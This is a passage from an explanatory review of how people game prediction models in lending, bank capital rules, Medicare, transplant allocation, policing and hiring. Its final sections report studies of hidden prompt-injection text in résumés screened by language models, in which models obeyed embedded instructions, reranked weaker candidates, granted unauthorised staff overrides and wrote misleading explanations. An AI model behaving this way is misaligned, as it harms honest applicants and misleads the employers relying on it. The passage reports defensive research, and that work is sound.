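where θ is the input's real weight, σ is the standard deviation of the error in what people hear, and *a* is how expensive the input is to change. Suppose the weight is 1, and *a* is 1 for group A and 2 for group B. With perfect information, A's members gain 0.5 each and B's gain 0.25. With a σ of 2, A's members lose 1.5 on average and B's lose only 0.75, because people who can afford larger changes waste more on the wrong ones.

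People who know that their information is unreliable, and discount it, avoid the largest losses. Avasarala and colleagues show that the gap between groups then stays within limits and is often smallest when the institution reveals only part of the rule. This is weak support for secrecy, because in their model, when there is a single input and both groups start with the same beliefs, group A always gains twice as much as group B, so the gap shrinks only when both gain less.

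### Fairness constraints that backfire

Some institutions train their models to treat groups more equally, for example by limiting the difference between their acceptance rates. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) found that gaming can make such a model less fair than an ordinary one, which they call fairness reversal. This can happen even if both groups are equally good at gaming.

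Suppose that a lender's applicants have these true scores:

| True score | Share of A at or above it | Share of B at or above it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 60 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 70 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

An ordinary model sets the cut-off at 60, which leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates. To narrow the gap to 15 points, the lender raises the cut-off to 70. This works on honest scores because a larger share of A than of B scores in the 60s. Suppose everyone can add 10 points to their score. The cut-off of 70 then admits everyone with a true score of at least 60, and the gap returns to 20 points. A cut-off of 60 would have admitted everyone with a true score of at least 50, for a gap of 10 points. The lender tried to make its rule fairer by excluding people in the 60s, but they had the most to gain from gaming.

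For models that use a single score, Estornell and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about the data, that reversal occurs over some range of gaming ability exactly when the fair model is stricter than the ordinary one. They also often found reversal in experiments on several datasets, including with models that use many inputs. A lender could avoid reversal by lowering the cut-off to narrow the gap, but it would then approve more people who can't repay. An institution that wants to avoid bad approvals will therefore tend to choose the kind of fairness constraint whose effect gaming can reverse.

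In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose to prevent reversal by telling people less about the fairness constraint. They argue that a public constraint helps the advantaged group game the rule. But they prove that, in their model, a secret constraint leads the institution to accept fewer qualified people and leads everyone to put more effort into misdirected changes. As a compromise, they suggest that the institution publish a list of constraints it might be using, such as equal acceptance rates or equal error rates, without revealing which one is in force. People guess which one it is, apply, and revise their guess after each decision. The researchers report that in experiments this produced smaller gaps between groups and more acceptances of qualified people than full disclosure or full secrecy.

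Hiding the fairness constraint may not work for long. Lv and colleagues prove that people's beliefs converge on the true constraint, which then becomes effectively public again. People would also learn at different rates, since someone who applies for one mortgage in ten years gets few chances to learn, while a group whose members share their results can learn quickly. In Estornell and colleagues' model, people respond to the cut-off, so a lender that hid its fairness constraint but published its cut-off would get the same reversal.

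### When two kinds of fairness can both hold

When two groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified, a model can't satisfy both error-rate balance and predictive parity, except in special cases (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016; Chouldechova, 2017). Error-rate balance means that the model accepts the same share of qualified people in each group, and the same share of unqualified people. Predictive parity means that accepted people are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from.

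For example, suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each of two groups, so its error rates are the same for both. If half of group A is qualified, 80% of the people it accepts from A are qualified. If a fifth of group B is qualified, only 50% of the people it accepts from B are qualified.

The result takes the share of qualified people as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let people decide whether to become qualified, for instance by complying with a regulation. A person does so if her cost *c* satisfies

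$$c \le r\,(T-F)$$

where *r* is what a favourable decision is worth to her, *T* is the chance of acceptance for someone who complies, and *F* is the chance for someone who doesn't. The institution can change how many people comply by changing *r*, which Penn and Patty call the stakes.

In one of their examples, costs in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. (Costs can be negative because some people prefer to comply anyway.) With the acceptance rates of 80% and 20% from above and stakes of 1 for everyone, 73% of A complies but only 34% of B. Among accepted people, 91% in A and 68% in B are compliant. If the institution raises the stakes for B to 2.67, 73% of B complies too, and 91% of accepted people in each group are compliant. The institution then achieves both error-rate balance and predictive parity, but only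 by making the same decision worth more than twice as much to members of B.

Penn and Patty prove that a combination like this always exists under mild conditions. When one group's costs are higher across the board, the stakes must also be unequal. In other cases, equal stakes can be enough, but they may discourage people from complying. The institution can satisfy both kinds of fairness with equal stakes, without discouraging anyone, only if there is some cost of zero or more at which the same share of each group would comply.

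Governments already attach different consequences to the same decision when they scale fines to income. A bank would have much more trouble defending better terms for one racial group for the same approval. Penn and Patty don't recommend any particular scheme. Their result doesn't help with gaming, because gaming leaves the share of qualified people in each group unchanged, so the original impossibility remains. It also doesn't apply to facts that are already fixed, such as a criminal record.

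### Would more human judgement be fairer?

Giving a score less weight reduces the advantage of people who can game it. But if the institution shifts that weight to its staff's judgment, their biases count for more. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues, 2021) reviews economic theories of where such bias comes from. Some people prefer one group, and better information about applicants won't change that. Others judge applicants by their beliefs about a group, which may be wrong without their knowing it.

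The example with two groups shows how the two disadvantages combine. Suppose the lender gives the score a weight of *w* and a loan officer's rating the rest. The officer rates members of A at their true scores but marks members of B down by *b* points. The lender accepts anyone whose combined figure reaches its cut-off. Members of A can still add 20 points to their scores and members of B can add 10, so a member of B needs a true score that is higher than A's by

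$$10w+(1-w)\,b$$

If the lender relies only on the score, A's advantage over B is 10 points. If the lender gives the officer half the weight and he marks B down by 4 points, the advantage falls to 7. If he marks B down by 16 points, it rises to 13. Moving weight to the officer helps B only if his bias is smaller than the 10 points A gains from gaming. B would benefit less if A's members were also better at impressing officers.

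The lender can't find out *b* by asking its officers, who may not know they are biased. In the bail study, the judges whose overrides did more harm also said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. But the lender can estimate the whole difference from its records by comparing borrowers it barely accepted. If those from B repay more often than those from A, the lender is still holding B to a higher standard, whether the cause is gaming or its officers' bias.

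## When does gaming lead to safety failures?

Even a little gaming can lead to a safety failure, because the agents with the most to gain from it are those who would fail an honest test. The danger grows when many institutions use the same model and so make the same mistakes at once. It also grows when harm takes years to appear, because until then the model's past accuracy is reassuring. The most damaging case, the collapse of American subprime mortgages, could also be explained by ordinary model error, and the cases that show gaming most clearly did limited damage.

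### Errors collect around the cut-off

A large European bank relied fully on a model for its consumer loans, and its loan officers responded by changing the model's inputs. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses data on all 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010. The model rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and the system automatically refused anyone rated worse than the cut-off. Officers couldn't override a refusal, but they could edit the figures and request a new rating. Their bonus, which could reach a quarter of their salary, depended on how much they lent and not on whether customers repaid.

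In one application from May 2009, an officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. This gave a rating of 12, one step worse than the cut-off. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, got another failing rating, returned to €10,000 and made the loan. The bank's official records kept only the last version. Few officers knew that a separate risk system stored every attempt.

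In January 2009 the bank grew worried about the economy and tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11, but it did not change the officers' sales targets. Applications first rated 12, which used to pass, now failed, and officers made 0.83 more attempts on them than before. The average number of attempts had jumped from 2.09 for a first rating of 14 to 3.23 for a 15 under the old cut-off, and it jumped from 1.93 for an 11 to 2.76 for a 12 under the new one.

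Officers might have been correcting honest mistakes, so Berg and colleagues checked how many of the loans defaulted within a year. These are the figures for loans that the bank accepted exactly at the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Defaults after one or two attempts | Defaults after more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (2008) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 11 (2009–10) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

For applicants rated two steps better than the cut-off, extra attempts made a difference of less than half a percentage point. An applicant's first rating predicted default but the later change did not, whereas genuine corrections should also have made the ratings more informative. Quick edits were a worse sign than slow ones. Cuts to a customer's recorded debts and costs, which an officer can make by leaving something out, were also a worse sign.

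This is very clear evidence of gaming. The pattern moved when the cut-off did, which is hard to explain just by supposing that officers worked hardest on applicants who differed in some unrecorded way. The problem would barely have shown in the bank's overall default rate, about 2.5%, because most loans were nowhere near the cut-off.

The harm fell mainly on the bank. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020, published version) puts it at 1.5 percentage points of return on equity. That is a large business loss but not a safety failure. It could become one if many banks paid their officers this way and then lost money in the same recession.

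Letting officers use their own judgement would not have solved the problem if their pay had stayed the same. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a lender moved officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. These officers, who had influence over approvals, made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%.

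### Banks that estimate their own risk

In bank regulation, the regulator is the institution and the banks are the agents. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. A bank estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within the next year, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. A lower estimate meant less capital, so banks gained by making borrowers look safe.

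*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests whether banks did this. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted the new approach, and these made about half of the loans in the data. They moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. The same firm could therefore have loans from two banks when only one of them had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default, but only that bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

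For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates affected their capital requirements. If a bank with nothing to gain from a lower estimate put the chance at 0.50%, a bank whose capital requirement depended on it would typically report between 0.36% and 0.39%. The lower estimates reduced the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

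The understatement was largest where banks gained most from it. It was greater for banks that were short of capital and for banks whose business was mostly lending. It was also greater for firms that already looked safe, because under the formula a small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital.

A recession can't explain the gap, since it would have affected both banks' estimates for the same firm. The banks also don't seem to have believed their own figures, because they charged similar or higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. It is less clear exactly what they did. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not describing outright fraud, and estimates for existing customers didn't fall when a bank moved them to the new system. The problem was worse for new loans. A bank might have gamed the model by omission if it stopped recording bad news about a firm. It might also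 have favoured firms whose weaknesses its model missed, in which case every input would still be accurate.

The shortfall was big enough to matter for safety. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. That implies an increase from about €46 billion to about €80 billion. The banks were the largest, whose failure would do the most harm, and they expanded their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the old method. The study measures how much protection against losses was missing, but it doesn't trace any bank's failure to a low estimate.

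The later rules, Basel III, let banks keep using their own models but limit how much capital the models can save them. The EU has been phasing in a floor since January 2025. Once fully phased in, it will keep a bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, at or above 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Based on the German averages, the floor might not have caught the typical understatement. With unbiased estimates, the formula gave an average risk weight of 59%, about 96% of the standard method's 61.6%. Cutting that by 12.5% to 17.5% leaves 79% to 84% of the standard figure, still above the floor. The floor should be more effective against banks that understate risk by much more than average.

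### When many institutions share a model

A shared model can turn a series of small failures into one large one. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 10% chance of using a model bad enough to ruin it. If the models are unrelated, about 10 banks will fail, and 30 or more failures are almost impossible. If all the banks use the same model, there is a 90% chance that none fails and a 10% chance that they all do. The expected number of failures is 10 in both cases, but a financial system can survive losing 10 banks much more easily than losing 100. Gaming adds to the danger because anyone who learns to game the shared model at one bank can do it at all of them.

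American subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit, came close to this. Rating agencies and investors valued them with similar models, according to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009). The models used recorded facts such as the borrower's credit score. They didn't capture what a lender might learn by looking more closely, for example that the borrower was about to lose her job or that an appraiser had inflated the house's value.

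Rajan and colleagues argue that lenders stopped looking closely at borrowers because they increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. Suppose a closer look at a borrower costs $500 and avoids an average of $1,000 in losses. Investors can't tell whether the lender looked, so they pay the same price either way, and the lender benefits only from looking into loans it keeps. A lender that sells 35% of its loans saves an average of $650 by looking, which is worth the cost, but one that sells 70% saves only $300, so it stops. Lenders sold about 35% of new subprime loans on average between 1997 and 2000, and about 70% from 2001.

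Interest rates changed as this account predicts. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained about 3% of the variation in borrowers' interest rates in 1997, and almost 50% in 2006. By 2006, lenders seem to have been setting rates on the recorded facts and ignoring most of the other information they could have learned.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. Of the loans from 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, but the model predicted only about 6%. The errors grew as securitisation spread, so they also tried refitting the model each year on all the earlier loans, and then giving it the actual change in house prices over the next two years. The table shows by how many percentage points each version underpredicted defaults.

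| Year of loan | Fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The last column is a generous test, because no lender could have known future house prices, and the model still missed a good deal. But Rajan and colleagues built this model themselves, along the lines of one from the rating agency S&P, so the results show what a model of that kind would have missed, but not how much any particular bank lost by trusting one. The study also doesn't compare a market that shares a model with one that doesn't, so the case for joint failure rests more on reasoning and on what happened next. An index of the securities that agencies had rated safest fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007.

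### Why past accuracy was reassuring

A model can be failing for years before its record shows it. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third, and a fifth of each year's loans default the following year. At the end of the third year, 60 of its 700 loans have defaulted, which is less than 9%. If it then stops lending, the figure reaches 20% a year later, even though the quality of its loans hasn't changed. Subprime lending grew similarly, with more than four times as many securitised loans in 2006 as in 2001.

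Rajan and colleagues fitted their model to earlier loans and tested it on loans made in 1999 and 2000 to borrowers who hadn't documented their income. Its average error was close to zero. A lender that ran the same test would have had good reason to trust the model, but the model became unreliable almost immediately afterwards.

Even constant refitting couldn't have kept up. Since it takes two years to see whether a loan will default, a lender at the start of 2006 had complete records only for loans made by the end of 2003. The refitted model in the table used loans up to 2005 to predict those of 2006, and was still wrong by 15 percentage points even though it used information that no lender had at the time. S&P didn't correct its own model until November 2007, when it raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

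German supervisors faced the same difficulty. They approved a bank's model only if the bank showed that it had used the model for at least three years and that the model measured risk well. But during those years, the bank could not lower its capital requirement by understating risk. Behn and colleagues compared loans from the year before the reform with loans from the year after. By 2010, the banks' estimates understated actual default rates by about one percentage point more for the newer loans, a big difference when the typical estimate was 0.38%. Banks also had to revalidate their models every year, but checking estimates against actual defaults reveals the problem only after the loans have gone bad.

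The interest rates that banks charged would have given an earlier warning, because they predicted defaults better than the banks' reported estimates did. A supervisor could have asked why loans reported as safer didn't have lower rates. This comparison works best as an occasional check, because if capital requirements depended on interest rates, banks would have a reason to lower rates and raise fees.

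### Was it gaming or ordinary error?

When a model that predicts mortgage defaults fails, that doesn't show that anyone gamed it. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested models on millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including loans to borrowers with good credit. They fitted each model on loans from one period and used it to predict defaults in another. Accuracy fell quickly for both traditional and machine-learning models. It also fell for loans made after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues blame had almost disappeared.

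Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failure to changes in the economy. Borrowers usually default because of something that happens after they take out the loan, such as a drop in the value of their house, and the link between such events and the facts on the application varies from year to year. Fitting the traditional model on a mixture of good and bad years generally made it more stable, but doing the same with the machine-learning model helped little. The mixture probably wouldn't have helped the traditional model if gaming had been the whole problem.

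This weakens the evidence from subprime lending but doesn't eliminate it. Ordinary drift can explain why a model fitted in 2000 failed in 2006, but it doesn't explain as well why the errors were larger for borrowers who hadn't documented their income, for whom a closer look mattered most. That difference appeared in loans from 2003 onwards and remained after Rajan and colleagues allowed for house prices. Borrowers with and without documented income also lived largely in the same areas. Most likely, the lenders' incentives made an ordinary forecasting failure considerably worse.

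Even so, borrowers were not gaming the model. If they had inflated their credit scores to get a loan, the scores should have dropped soon afterwards, particularly among borrowers with low scores, where the model did worst. Rajan and colleagues looked for this and found that drops were more common among borrowers with high scores. The inputs were mostly accurate, so stricter checks on them would have found little to correct, but the sort of person who got a loan with a given score had changed. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes lenders as favouring loans that looked good on the facts investors could see, even when facts investors couldn't see pointed the other way.

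Private securitisation of this kind had not recovered by 2020, but reliance on models was growing for other reasons. In October 2019 federal regulators raised the limit for home mortgages without a full appraisal from $250,000 to $400,000. Lenders can use a computer's estimate of the house's value for loans below that limit. Kiefer and Mayock warn that automated lenders are especially exposed when a model stops working, whether or not gaming is the reason.

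### Formulas that reward looking worse

Agents sometimes gain by looking sicker or needier than they are. Medicare, the American public health programme for older people, pays private insurers to cover some of its members. It pays more for members with more serious diagnoses, because otherwise insurers would try to attract only healthy people. The insurer that gets the money also reports the diagnoses, and a formula turns them into a risk score without anyone at Medicare judging the individual case.

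Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimate that members of these private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments. Comparing the two groups' scores would not have shown this, since sicker or healthier people may prefer private plans. Geruso and Layton (2014), in *Upcoding or Selection?*, show how to separate the two explanations. Suppose a county has 1,000 members with an average score of 1.00, and 100 of them switch to private plans. If switching only sorts people differently, the county's average stays at 1.00, because the same people live there. If the average rises to 1.01, the scores of those who switched must have gone up by an average of 0.10.

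The extra cost came to more than $2 billion a year, according to UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015). Scores rose most at insurers owned by doctors, where the people who record diagnoses share in the payment. This is good evidence that the payment formula changed the inputs, but it doesn't show how much of the change was gaming. Some of the extra diagnoses may have been real illnesses that traditional Medicare did not record. An inflated score wastes public money, but it isn't a safety failure on its own because it doesn't cause anything dangerous to be judged safe.

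To compensate for inflated scores, Medicare cuts every private plan's scores by 5.9%. That roughly cancels an inflation of 6%, but a plan that inflates its scores by 16% still ends up with scores about 9% too high. Geruso recommended giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. Medicare has since moved in that direction with a new version of the formula, which it phased in between 2024 and 2026 and which counts about 2,000 fewer diagnosis codes.

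A misleading input to the system that allocates donor hearts can lead to another patient's death. In October 2018 the United States replaced three levels of priority for a heart transplant with six, and tied several to the treatment a patient was receiving. Patients with a balloon pump in the aorta went into the second-highest level, above most of those on drugs alone. Transplant centres then began using balloon pumps much more often. Hearts are scarce, so if a centre gives the pump to a patient who would have managed on drugs, a sicker patient elsewhere may wait longer and die.

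The records would be accurate, since the patient does have a balloon pump. But the rise in the use of these pumps doesn't prove gaming. The new rules also lowered the priority of many patients with long-term implanted pumps, which gave doctors a reason to reconsider the alternatives, and a doctor may sincerely think that a balloon pump and an early transplant are best for the patient. If patients who got a balloon pump after 2018 had better blood pressure and blood flow just before getting it than earlier patients did, centres were probably using the pumps partly to raise patients' priority. Centres now generally have to show that drugs failed or were unsuitable before a patient with a balloon pump gets the higher priority. This makes it harder to use the pump to move a patient up the list, though centres still judge when drugs have failed.

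### When checking the riskiest people backfires

Institutions often use predictions to decide whom to check, and even perfectly accurate predictions can make matters worse. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made this argument about policing in *Against Prediction* (2007). Checks deter people as well as catching them, and moving checks to a higher-risk group takes them away from everyone else. If the extra checks deter few offences in the higher-risk group, and having fewer checks leads everyone else to commit many more, total offences rise.

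Suppose an authority can make 200 checks. A higher-risk group has 1,000 members and a lower-risk group has 4,000. At first the authority makes 100 checks in each group, picking people at random. It then makes all 200 checks in the higher-risk group, which prevents 5 offences there but adds 15 in the lower-risk group, which it no longer checks.

| | 100 checks in each group | All 200 in the higher-risk group |
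|---|---|---|
| Offences in the higher-risk group | 200 | 195 |
| Offences in the lower-risk group | 200 | 215 |
| Total offences | 400 | 410 |
| Offenders caught | 25 | 39 |

The total rises by 10, but the share of the authority's checks that catch an offender also rises, from one in eight to almost one in five. Anyone who judged the policy by this success rate would want to keep it.

The policy's effect on safety depends on whether checks happen in time to prevent harm. If they don't, the 10 extra offences cause 10 extra harms. If they do, as when airport security finds a weapon before a flight, only the offenders who get through cause harm, and their number falls slightly, from 375 to 371. Harcourt's argument is therefore stronger for crimes that the police investigate afterwards than for searches that prevent harm.

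The usual reply is that the outcome depends on how each group responds. If the extra checks had prevented 20 offences in the higher-risk group instead of 5, the total would have fallen by 5. Harcourt had reasons to expect a weak response from some groups that police single out, such as people with few legal ways to earn a living. But that is a guess about behaviour, and it could be wrong for tax evaders or companies that sell unsafe products.

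Past success rates can't settle the question, because they show who offends, not who would stop if checked more often. The authority would have to vary the rate of checks at random across places or periods and measure how offences changed in both groups. It would also have to count offences independently of the checks, for example by surveying victims. Otherwise it would miss the 15 new offences, because they would happen in a group it had stopped checking.

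## What changes when language models write and judge the inputs?

Language models make written inputs much easier to improve, and many institutions now use the same technology to read them. An applicant can produce a polished letter in seconds, and a model that scores it may respond to wording unrelated to her ability. An AI system can also supply inputs on its own behalf, such as when it reports how likely it is to succeed at a job it would be paid to do.

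### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Employers used to learn something from a tailored cover letter because writing one took some workers more effort than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tailored letter improves a programmer's chance of a job by an amount worth $1 to her. A programmer who understands the job can write one in $0.50 worth of her time, while one who doesn't needs $2 worth. Only the first writes a tailored letter, so the employer can infer that she understands the job. If a language model cuts the cost to $0.05 for both, they both send one and the employer learns nothing from it.

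In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. Their data cover about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own letter-writing tool in April 2023. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the job. Letters that a worker had reused almost word for word got no credit for tailoring.

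Before ChatGPT, workers averaged only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter. Those who took longer wrote higher-scoring letters and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers therefore had good reason to prefer a worker who sent a tailored letter, even at a higher price.

| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
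| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star rating for each point of letter score | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

The letters' scores became more spread out, but the differences between them were less informative. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took workers longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the letter. The site records the time and could show it to employers, but workers would then have a reason to leave the page open while they did something else.

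Employers still gave letters more than half of their old value, although the scores no longer predicted ratings. They may have been slow to adjust. But only hired workers have ratings, and a worker hired despite a poor letter probably had some other strength, which would hide part of any remaining link between letters and good work.

### Who gets hired when letters stop working

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers would have to compete mainly on price, and more able workers tend to have higher costs, so they can't bid as low. Their profiles would not help much, because the information employers can see in them explains only about 3% of the variation in ability.

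In the simulation, average pay falls by 5% and workers' total gains fall by 4%. Employers gain very slightly because, although they hire weaker workers, they pay them less. They would therefore have little reason to pay for a better signal, even though the most able workers would benefit from one. The simulation assumes that letters have no value as a signal, and its figures don't measure actual hiring on the site after ChatGPT.

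In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of the site's writing tool. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers compared workers with and without access, using data on 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. Using the tool made letters 1.3 standard deviations more tailored, and the workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most.

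After the launch, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. Workers who still wrote their own careful letters got less benefit from them because other people had stopped writing theirs.

Employers turned to workers' records instead. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises past work, rose by 22%. Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulable scores implies that employers should do roughly this, since a work history is much harder to manipulate than a letter. But it puts newcomers at a disadvantage, however able they are, because they have no history on the site.

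Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled or how much they paid. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulation, but the two results are compatible. Galdin and Silbert predict that the share of jobs filled would fall by only 1.5% even if letters were worthless, and the number of hires doesn't measure how able the new workers are. The data also end five months after the launch, which may be too soon to see the full effect.

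*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages, which recruiters pay less attention to. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that in theory applicants' access to these models can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. It might reduce them when the quality of the writing was misleading. For example, correcting the grammar of a good engineer who writes in her second language makes her application a more accurate guide to her engineering.

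### Hidden text in real résumés

When a language model screens résumés, it receives both the employer's rules and the applicant's evidence as text. An applicant may therefore be able to affect how the model applies the rules, as well as the information it has about her. Some applicants try to do this by adding text that software reads but a person looking at the page doesn't see.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the production systems of hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They found hidden text aimed at the screener in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these résumés, the hidden text contained only professional content, such as extra skills, and no explicit instruction to the model. Hiding skills in the file is gaming if the applicant has them and falsification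 if she doesn't, but the text alone doesn't show whether she has them.

The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but its data show a peak. In the longer of its two datasets, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other dataset, which starts in mid-2024, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Only the estimated number of such résumés kept rising, because hireEZ was processing more applications. The figures from 2019 show that the practice is older than screening by language models. Applicants were already trying to influence keyword-matching software.

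The 1% estimate could be too high or too low. Manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false positives, which would reduce the share to about 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues still call their estimate a lower bound, because the detector may have missed some cases. They checked 100 unflagged résumés and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3% among all unflagged résumés, so the true share could be several times higher.

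An employer can't rely on general-purpose detectors to find this hidden text. Of the three that Zhang and colleagues tried, two found no more than 7% of the manipulated résumés, because they look for instructions and most of the hidden text contains none. The third flagged nearly every résumé, manipulated or not. For their counts, Zhang and colleagues used a detector that looks for text a person would not see on the page, then has a language model judge whether it is a deliberate attempt to influence the screener. This detector costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, so an employer can check every application instead of auditing a sample.

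Because the records don't include hiring decisions, this study of real résumés shows how common hidden text is but not whether it has ever helped anyone get a job.

### What such text does to a ranking

The evidence on effects comes from experiments with invented candidates. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to rank ten applicants for an IT support job in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. To some résumés they added a sentence that contained no new qualification. Only one of the two versions of this sentence gave the model an explicit instruction. The table shows the results when one of ten equally qualified applicants used the sentence.

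| Screening model | Average gain, no instruction | Average gain, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 places | 4.1 places |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 places | 2.4 places |

An applicant picked at random from ten equal applicants starts in place 5.5 on average, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. The text's effect on DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings was close to that maximum.

The advantage shrank as more applicants used the text, and it was close to zero once eight or more of the ten did. Some of this is bound to happen in any ranking. If *k* of ten equal applicants take the top *k* places, each gains an average of

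$$\frac{10+1}{2}-\frac{k+1}{2}=\frac{10-k}{2}$$

places. That comes to 4.5 places for one applicant, 1 place for eight and none for ten. The result therefore doesn't show that the models became any better at ignoring the text. Applicants who leave it out can also lose a lot when it is common, since everyone else may move above them. Honest applicants then have to choose between copying the others and falling to the bottom.

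In a second experiment, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had only five years. When one of the less experienced applicants used text with an instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that person up by 6.5 places on average. The average starting place of the weaker five was eighth at worst, so this gain put the manipulated résumé first or second on average. Weaker candidates must therefore have usually outranked stronger ones in this case, although Baxi and colleagues say that this could happen occasionally. With GPT-4o-mini, the gain was only 2.6 places, and text without an instruction had almost no effect.

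If about 1% of real applicants use hidden text, most of those who do have no competitor who also uses it. In randomly formed groups of ten, about 9% would contain one such résumé and fewer than 0.5% would contain two or more. In the experiments, hidden text worked best when only one applicant used it. But most real hidden text lists skills, while Baxi and colleagues added a single sentence that mentioned no skills, so their results may not apply to real résumés. They also tested only one job, and one of the models they used, GPT-4o-mini, is now old.

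### Testing a screener before using it

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) audited four newer models using 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India. This was also an experiment and did not examine employers' live systems. Without safeguards, three of the four models frequently obeyed instructions placed in a résumé. The safeguards warned the model that the résumé was evidence to assess and marked it off from the employer's rules.

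The audit's introduction reports that safeguards of this kind cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%. In the detailed results, however, Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the instructions, while the warning alone was enough to stop GPT-OSS-120B from doing so. An employer would therefore need to repeat the test whenever it changed models, because a safeguard that worked with one may not work with the next.

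Staff can try to influence a screener too, like the loan officers who edited applications until the bank's model accepted them. When the model had no rules about who could change its decisions, it granted 65% of unauthorised staff's requests to waive a requirement and shortlist a candidate. Explicit permission rules reduced this to 6%, and marking off the request as well reduced it further. With both safeguards, three of the four models still complied with every authorised request.

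The models' explanations were a poor defence against manipulation. In all 93 cases where a manipulation attempt reversed a decision, the model's explanation also contained a new fault. One explanation listed a requirement as met although the candidate had failed it before the attempt. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could therefore find a bad decision convincing, and needs to check the explanation against the résumé.

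Roy and colleagues also found errors that had nothing to do with manipulation. When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Another model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 after Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications. It still shortlisted the candidate every time, so an employer that asked only for a yes or no would not have noticed the difference.

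### When an AI system overstates its confidence

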